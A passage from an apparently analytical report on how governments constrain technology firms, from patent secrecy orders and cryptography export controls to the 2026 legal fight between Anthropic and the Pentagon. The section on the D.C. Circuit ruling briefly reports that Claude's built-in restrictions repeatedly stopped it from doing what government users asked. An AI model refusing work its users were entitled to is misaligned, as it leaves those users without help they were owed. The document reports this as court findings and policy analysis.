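A secrecy order lasts one year, according to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), but agencies can renew it every year for as long as they think the national interest requires. The inventor can petition against the order, appeal within the executive branch, and claim compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest. It is hard to prove a loss when the inventor could never show the invention to a customer. Two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, settled their claim against the Air Force for $63,000 in 2015.

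According to *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026), 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in February 2026, slightly more than the 6,471 that FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists for the end of fiscal 2024. The FAS figures also show that new orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024. None of those 356 were "John Doe" orders, the Patent Office's term for orders imposed on private inventors. Hansen gives 18 such orders for fiscal 2025. In peacetime the Act seems to apply mainly to people who already work with the government.

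Governments can make much more private research secret in wartime. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office made more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25 (Gross, 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. Reviewers from four agencies considered the sensitive wartime applications. A recommendation from one agency was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it. Most orders therefore stayed in place until the government cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

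Gross could not simply compare secret patents with open ones, because officials had picked out the more important inventions. The common end date offered a way around this. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from the summer of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. If secrecy reduces later invention, the secret patents from early in the war should have done worse, relative to open patents of the same age and field, than those from the end of the war. In simplified form, Gross estimated:

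*cited by a later patent = βₜ × (secret, filed in year t) + δₜ × (reviewed, filed in year t) + field-and-year effect + grant-year effect + error*

Here βₜ measures how much more likely secret patents filed in year t were to be cited later than those filed in 1940, and δₜ measures the same for all patents that officials reviewed, including those they left open. Among firms outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to attract a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern for patents that officials had reviewed but left open, or when firms cited their own earlier patents. The second result makes sense because a secrecy order did not hide a firm's own inventions from it. The difference came from citations in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed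 other inventors from building on these inventions rather than prevented it.

The evidence on commercial use is more limited. Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue for 572 new technical terms from wartime chemical patents. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This is consistent with a temporary ban on sales, but the data come from one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes.

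Firms with a high share of patents made secret by the orders also tended to leave the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing in those fields but stopped applying for patents, which the data can't show. Large companies lost less, and Gross notes that some might gain if secrecy holds back their rivals. A secrecy regime for AI could therefore increase concentration even if no official intended it.

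Secrecy seems to have kept the inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the government lifted the orders. But wartime censorship and military classification were in force at the same time and may also have kept the inventions out of print. Nor can we tell from printed words what foreign spies learned.

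### Cryptography

Governments did most of the serious work on codes until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then warned an engineers' association that a talk by Hellman's group might violate export law. The warning was unofficial, and the talk went ahead after Stanford consulted its lawyers, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

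In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and on Carl Nicolai and colleagues in Seattle, who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler. Davida's order gave no reason, time limit or way to appeal. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October, as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts.

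Some NSA officials had opposed the Nicolai order from the start. A declassified agency history, quoted on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that the research and communications security directorates saw no reason to classify the scrambler. One senior official said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The operations directorate disagreed and got its way for a few months. A later report to the U.S. House of Representatives concluded that invention secrecy "functions today without peacetime philosophy or scrutiny".

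Export rules gave the government more control than secrecy orders had. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s they could usually get one only for keys of up to about 40 bits. American companies mostly obeyed the rules and shipped weakened versions to foreign customers. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers.

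Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the government didn't apply the export rules to books. Volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version of the code and turned it back into a working program.

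The Clinton administration tried a compromise in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with legal authorisation. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. During a call, the chip sent a block of data from which anyone with both halves could recover the key to that conversation. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. A user could try all 65,536 possibilities and send a fake block that passed the check but was useless to the police. Using the chip was voluntary, few people outside the government bought it, and the project faded away.

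The legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The Justice Department had already advised the White House in a 1978 memo that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private researchers from publishing their ideas. The U.S. Congress printed the memo in the record of its 1980 hearings.

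From January 2000, companies could export consumer encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. But the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for years. Websites and browsers also continued to support the weak codes designed to meet the controls, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

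### Why secrecy lasted longer for atomic weapons

| Factor | Atomic weapons | Cryptography | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None beyond a computer | Enough chips to run the model, which many people can rent | Enough chips to train a model |
| Cost of reproduction | Years of work by a state | Often one good programmer | Almost nothing to copy the file, but a full training run to replace it | Often low for somebody who knows what worked |
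| Prior publication | Basic physics, but few design details | The central ideas, from 1976 | None for closed models, everything for open ones | Most of the foundations, but not the latest improvements |
| Commercial demand | For power, not bombs | High, from banks and software companies | Mostly for using the model, not for owning the file | Mostly for the models that result |
| Courts | One ban, never tested on appeal | Rulings in favour of publication, but no final one in Bernstein | Unsettled | Probably strong protection for published papers |

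All five factors favoured the government more in atomic weapons than in cryptography, so these two cases can't show how much each factor mattered. The need for scarce material was probably the most important. The Progressive case offers some evidence for this. The secrecy of the hydrogen bomb's design failed in 1979, but the controls on uranium and plutonium remained, and there is no public sign that the magazine's article gave any country the bomb. By contrast, anyone who downloaded PGP had everything needed to use it.

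Model weights fall between a bomb design and PGP in how well secrecy can contain them. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights needs a lot of computing power to serve millions of customers, but can run a few copies on rented chips, so one leak could undo the secrecy almost completely. But a company can guard a single file far more easily than a government can police everything that cryptographers write. Independent researchers also can't rediscover a particular set of weights; they have to train a comparable model, which few organisations can afford.

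Training methods are much harder to keep secret. Warren's 1979 ruling mentions the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. A good AI researcher can likewise learn a lot from a new model's behaviour, price and speed. But leaked methods are still expensive to use, because a frontier training run takes an enormous number of chips. A government worried about leaks might therefore do better to control chips than to classify papers.

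British intelligence had a similar problem with public-key cryptography. Its mathematicians had discovered the main ideas by 1974, but researchers at Stanford and MIT found them independently within a few years. The British work stayed secret until 1997, which denied its inventors credit but did not keep the invention from others.

Commercial demand might create less pressure against secrecy for AI than it did for cryptography. Export rules on cryptography stopped American software companies from selling their best product abroad. An AI company can sell answers from its model while keeping the weights and methods secret, and most frontier companies prefer to do that. A secrecy order on closed weights would mainly change who inside the company could work with them and where it could store them. Commercial pressure would come if the government also blocked the service customers were paying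 for. Companies that publish their weights would object much sooner.

The courts are a less dependable protection than the Bernstein case suggests. In the Progressive and Bernstein cases, the government gave way before a higher court could settle the matter, and it withdrew both 1978 orders after protests. This helped the people involved but left the wider legal question open. Bernstein's argument also applies better to training methods than to weights, because researchers can read the ideas in a paper or program but learn almost nothing from reading a file of billions of numbers. A court might therefore protect a paper on training methods and still let the government restrict the weights. The government could also try export rules, which already treat some AI models differently depending on whether their weights are public.

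The Invention Secrecy Act would give the government little help in making a company's weights or methods secret. It applies to patent applications, and a company can keep both as trade secrets without applying for a patent. Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but would have trouble defining what it covered. Restricted Data, the born-secret category for nuclear information, concerns weapons and a few materials, while the methods that train a frontier model also train translation software and medical tools. A definition broad enough to cover the important work would also make some university courses illegal.

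The harm that Gross found could also be greater in AI, because the field moves so fast. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has continued, a developer cut off from a year of improvements would need nearly three times as much compute as its rivals to match their results. The real figure would be lower, because the developer would find some of the improvements independently. But the estimate suggests that secrecy would hurt small companies most, as it did in the war.

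### Secrecy without an order

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Their joint statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

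Three federal bodies, including the NSA, had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December, saying they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

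On the public evidence, this was not state seizure. The companies describe consultation rather than an order, and they had good reasons to keep quiet. Publishing the methods would have exposed their customers and themselves, and security researchers commonly warn the people who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. Outsiders don't know what the government would have done if one company had wanted to publish. The government also benefited. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so early notice may have given it knowledge that foreign governments lacked.

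That advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third with a similar model could probably do the same, and everyone now knows from the announcements that there are weaknesses to find. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The methods would stay secret for long only if those safeguards worked and nobody else released a model that could find the same weaknesses.

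## Governments ordering companies to serve

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses willingly. When a company is unwilling, a government can often order it to help. This compulsion usually costs the government less than appropriation, because the government owes owners the value of property it takes but may owe little or nothing for giving an order.

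During the First World War, the US government requisitioned a steel company's whole output of steel plate for 1918. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price and sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated Omnia's contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. If the army demanded priority access to an AI model today, it would have to pay the AI company for the service. But the other customers would probably get nothing for their slower service, and the company would bear the cost if they left. Owners can argue that an order goes so far that it amounts to a taking, but they rarely win.

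### The Defense Production Act

The main American law of this kind is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven parts, called titles, are still in force.

Title I lets the president give government orders priority. A company that receives a priority order must generally accept it, fill it before its other orders and pass the priority on to its own suppliers. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from customers who sue over the delay. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Pentagon routinely places such orders, mostly for ordinary military supplies.

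Title I also covers allocation, or deciding who gets scarce materials, services or facilities. Federal officials used the Act to allocate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A president could try to make cloud companies reserve AI chips for the army or for one favoured developer. The statute limits the president's power to control the general distribution of a material. As the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The report presents this as a condition on all of Title I, but an ordinary priority order needs no such finding.

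Title II of the Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government would therefore need another law to confiscate a company's weights or data centres.

Under Title III, the government offers companies money instead of giving them orders. The Trump administration has mostly used the Act this way in 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for power lines, coal plants and $42 million of work on a gas pipeline. The money can also give the government influence over a company. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under Title III, which put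 the Pentagon in line to become its largest shareholder. The Act doesn't explicitly authorise buying shares.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand any information needed to administer the Act. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier AI company. President Biden relied on the Act in 2023 to require AI companies to share safety test results, and President Trump repealed that order in 2025. Title VII also allows voluntary agreements with industry when the president finds that conditions may threaten national defence. Trump made that finding for munitions in June 2026 (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains*, 2026).

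The Act was in force on 5 December 2026, but most of it was due to expire six days later. It had lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended it to January 2026 and again to September. The stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress had not passed another budget by 30 November, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). A company would be unwise to count on a lapse, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times. A few provisions also never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

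A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April would extend the Act to 2031 and limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. It would also raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000 and keep any shareholding bought under the Act below 15 per cent. The limit on Title I would be fairly loose, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own authority. Dozens are in force at any time, including one over Iran that dates from 1979.

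### Could the Act force a company to make a different product?

When the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, it could have been demanding either the existing model without the contract terms that ruled out some military uses, or a version without the model's built-in safeguards. Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, quotes Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, who said either demand would be unprecedented because the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something that the company considered unsafe. Dodge expected the government to lose in court.

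The company's best argument is that priority concerns which customers are served first, whereas a demand for new safeguards concerns what the company makes. The regulations for priority orders let a company reject an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale. The second ground would help a company that applies the same usage policy to every customer much more than one that has already relaxed the policy for some.

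The government would reply that a retrained model is the same service with different settings. AI companies routinely adjust their models for customers, and Yona writes in *Anthropic Starts Legal Battle With Government Over “Supply-Chain Risk” Classification* that defence contractors already had custom models based on Anthropic's technology. The government could also cite General Motors as a company that was ordered to make a new product. In March 2020, Trump ordered the carmaker to accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. But GM had already agreed to build ventilators with another company, so the case is a weak precedent for ordering a company to make a product it objects to.

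The company seems to have the stronger argument when the government wants a retrained model. The arguments are more evenly matched when the government wants contract terms dropped, because the company would be delivering what it already makes. No court decided either question, because the government blacklisted Anthropic's products instead of using the Act.

### Yahoo and Lavabit

Other laws let governments demand technical help with surveillance, and companies have challenged such demands in court. In 2007 the US government ordered Yahoo to hand over the communications of users it believed to be abroad, without an individual warrant for each. Yahoo could easily have complied, since it stored the messages on its own servers, but it refused because it thought the orders unconstitutional. The dispute went to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, and Yahoo lost in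 April 2008. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply in May while it appealed. It lost the appeal in August. The public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, run by its founder, Ladar Levison. In June 2013, just after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, the FBI demanded data on whom he was emailing through Lavabit and when. Levison had designed the service so that he couldn't read customers' stored messages without their passwords. But he held the private keys that protected the connection between customers and the site, and anyone with those keys could capture the passwords as customers logged in.

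Levison offered to collect the data on the one user himself for $3,500. The government rejected the offer and obtained an order for the keys, which would have exposed every customer. He handed them over as eleven pages of print too small to use, and the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He gave in after two days and then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his legal arguments properly in the lower court, so it never decided whether the government could demand the keys.

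### Apple's phones and backups

After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. Apple had extracted data from locked iPhones for investigators before, but in 2014 it changed its software so that it no longer could. The phone also limited how fast anyone could guess the passcode and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

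In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these limits. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. The FBI couldn't write the software itself, because the phone would only accept software carrying Apple's digital signature. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten people two to four weeks, but argued that no law allowed such an order and that the tool would endanger other customers. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another judge agreed that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order. The San Bernardino case ended in March without a ruling on Apple's objections, because the FBI paid an outside firm to get into the phone.

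The British government made a broader demand in January 2025. According to press reports, it ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups anywhere in the world, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a backup only on the customer's devices. Apple could not open these backups, so complying would have meant redesigning the feature for everybody.

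Apple instead stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025 and challenged the order before a tribunal. The US director of national intelligence announced that August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But by October the British press was reporting a new order limited to British users, and at the end of 2025 Apple still did not offer the feature there. The British government had still got part of what it wanted without winning in court, because Apple holds the keys to most ordinary backups and can hand over their contents when it receives a valid warrant.

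### Inability and refusal

Yahoo could comply but refused, so a court could increase the fines until it gave in. Apple could not open its customers' encrypted backups, whatever the fine. In American courts, someone accused of disobeying an order has a defence if compliance is truly impossible, although it generally fails if they created the impossibility to avoid the order. A company therefore has to build the inability to comply into its system before the order arrives.

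Congress wrote a similar distinction into a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap. A company doesn't have to decrypt customers' calls unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

A company that cannot comply directly can usually still help in some way, though. Levison could not read stored mail, but he held the encryption keys for the connection. Apple could not extract data from the phone, but it could sign software that would weaken the phone's defences. In both cases investigators asked for the one thing the company could still do. The British order went further and demanded that the company give itself an ability it lacked. British law can also require a company to give notice of planned changes to its systems, which makes it harder for the company to quietly remove its own ability to comply.

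Four cases can't show how often resistance works. Companies that comply rarely announce it, and secrecy rules hide many disputes from the public, as they hid Yahoo's name for five years.

### A company that hosts its own model

How far an AI company could use the defence of inability depends on what the state demands and where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Can the company read users' requests? | Can it change the model's behaviour? | Can it cut users off? |
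|---|---|---|---|
| On servers the company controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On servers designed to hide requests from their operator | Only by changing the software | Yes | Yes |
| In a customer's own secure data centre | Usually not | Only if the customer installs a new version | Only with difficulty |

An AI company could probably protect users' private requests from government orders more easily than anything else. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs some of its AI features on servers meant to keep even Apple's staff from seeing users' requests. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, and its devices send data only to servers running that software. A government could still order Apple to change the software, but the change would be hard to keep secret.

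It is much harder for a company to make itself unable to change its model. A company that trained its model to refuse military tasks is in roughly the same position as Apple in 2016. Its current model won't do the work, but it has the weights, tools and staff to make one that will. It can't give these up, because it needs them to build its next model. It would also have a weaker case than Apple did for calling the work a heavy burden, since AI companies routinely retrain their models.

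A company might require people in several countries to approve each new version before it runs. That would guard against a single official or executive acting alone, but if the company could cancel the arrangement, an American judge would probably order it to. A company can give up control of a model completely by publishing its weights, though only for that version.

Being unable to comply does not protect a company from the state. The government can ban the product, pass a law requiring a different design, or pay somebody else to do the work, as the FBI did. Levison could respond by closing a small business overnight, but an AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments cannot. Apple lost only one optional feature in one foreign country, which it could easily withstand, whereas an AI company's own government can threaten its largest market, its data centres and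 its staff's visas all at once.

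## How governments have already exerted control over frontier AI companies

In 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from military business and from every company that does military business. In June the government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which took both off the market for everyone. It has also set up voluntary testing of new models and bought shares in a chipmaker. China directs its AI companies mostly without owning them.

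### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The contract terms for Claude Gov allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

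That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law was not designed for what AI can do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

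On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

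President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out, and he threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies like these. If they had obeyed the announcement literally, Anthropic might not have survived.

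OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety arrangements were "safety theater". The agreement made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon had another supplier of frontier models.

The formal letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March were much narrower than the two announcements, excluding the company only from certain Pentagon technology purchases, under two different laws. The same morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. It is hard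 to believe that the officials involved thought Anthropic might sabotage its own products.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under one of the laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, can go to an ordinary federal court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco. Challenges under the other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

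Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the army's technology supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

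Lin went further in her final ruling on 27 August, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had broken the law it relied on. The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. It largely abandoned that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic, which it based mainly on the company's statements to the press.

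Judge Lin struck down the § 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that overly constrained models might stop working during an important operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term rather than Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *US appeals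 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a supplier openly arguing about its contract does not fit that description. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. The majority used a broad dictionary definition of "manipulate", which is to control something skilfully. Under that reading, Anthropic's motives don't matter, and the law can treat a company that openly restricts what its product does as a supply-chain risk, just as it can a spy who hides a flaw in the product.

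Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She concluded from the law's text and history that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same objection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the records of Congress point to narrower threats than the dictionary definitions the majority used.

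The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor, neither of which § 3252 authorises. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, an area where courts usually defer to the military. Section 4713 also lets an agency act before hearing from the company if it declares the matter urgent, which helps explain why the two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing.

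The different laws can't fully explain the courts' disagreement, though. Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, yet the courts disagreed about why he did it. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, because it explains why officials kept negotiating with a company they had just called a threat. But the Pentagon may not have needed a better motive to stop buying from Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from a group that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason for the military to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to forbid a contractor to buy Claude for unrelated work.

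The rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts. Contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, and other agencies may use it too. MeriTalk described almost the same position in April, after the provisional rulings. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are thin evidence for a prediction, but they show that the court sometimes reverses a ruling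 by three of its judges.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While the lawsuits were under way, the government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

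US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. Governments developed this rule for blueprints and laboratory work, where a company knows who is receiving the technology. A company that sells an AI model over the internet usually doesn't know its users' citizenship, and many of its customers build the model into products for users of their own.

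The directive barred foreigners from using the two models but, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had no quick way to separate Americans from foreigners, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks would limit the damage from another order, but they would also make orders like this easier to issue, since officials could bar foreigners without angering American customers.

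If the directive had lasted, the part about employees could have slowed Anthropic's research, even though the directive didn't cover training new models. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, and a company can't easily find flaws in a model or build its successor if those researchers aren't allowed to use it.

The government cited national security, but its letter didn't specify the concern. Anthropic complied and apologised to its customers, but objected that the precedent could freeze the release of any new model, according to Nachez in *Anthropic forced to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The objection has some force, because every frontier model has abilities that could worry a security official, and a company that doesn't know the concern can't fix it or show that it is mistaken. Explaining a serious vulnerability in writing might help others exploit it, but that risk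 would justify explaining it to the company confidentially, not leaving the company to guess.

Anthropic worked with the government while the controls were in place. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

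The order lasted 18 days, far less than the Pentagon lawsuits, in which Lin took almost six months to reach a final decision on the blacklisting. That short duration is part of what makes this kind of power effective. A company that has lost its newest products will usually find it quicker to satisfy officials than to sue them, so the courts may never rule on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic fought the Pentagon over a contract it could afford to lose, but it cooperated when the government stopped its sales.

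### Voluntary testing

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 takes a milder approach. Companies can volunteer to give officials access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials can use the time to look for dangerous abilities and warn the agencies that would have to deal with them. This is not state seizure, because the company still decides whether to release the model.

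The order may be less voluntary in practice than on paper, because companies may give early access out of fear of an export ban. In the same month, the government took two models off the market with a single letter. A company might reasonably expect early access to make such a letter less likely, or at least to lead officials to raise their concerns before customers depended on the model. Access also gives officials the knowledge they would need to write a more precise order. The programme may still be a good idea, since officials who understand a model are less likely to panic about it.

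### Buying shares

The US government has also begun to buy shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to buy just under 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, about a sixth less than the market price, using grants that it had already awarded to Intel but had not yet paid. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign over his past investments in China. Intel therefore seems to have agreed less freely than a company selling shares to an ordinary investor would.

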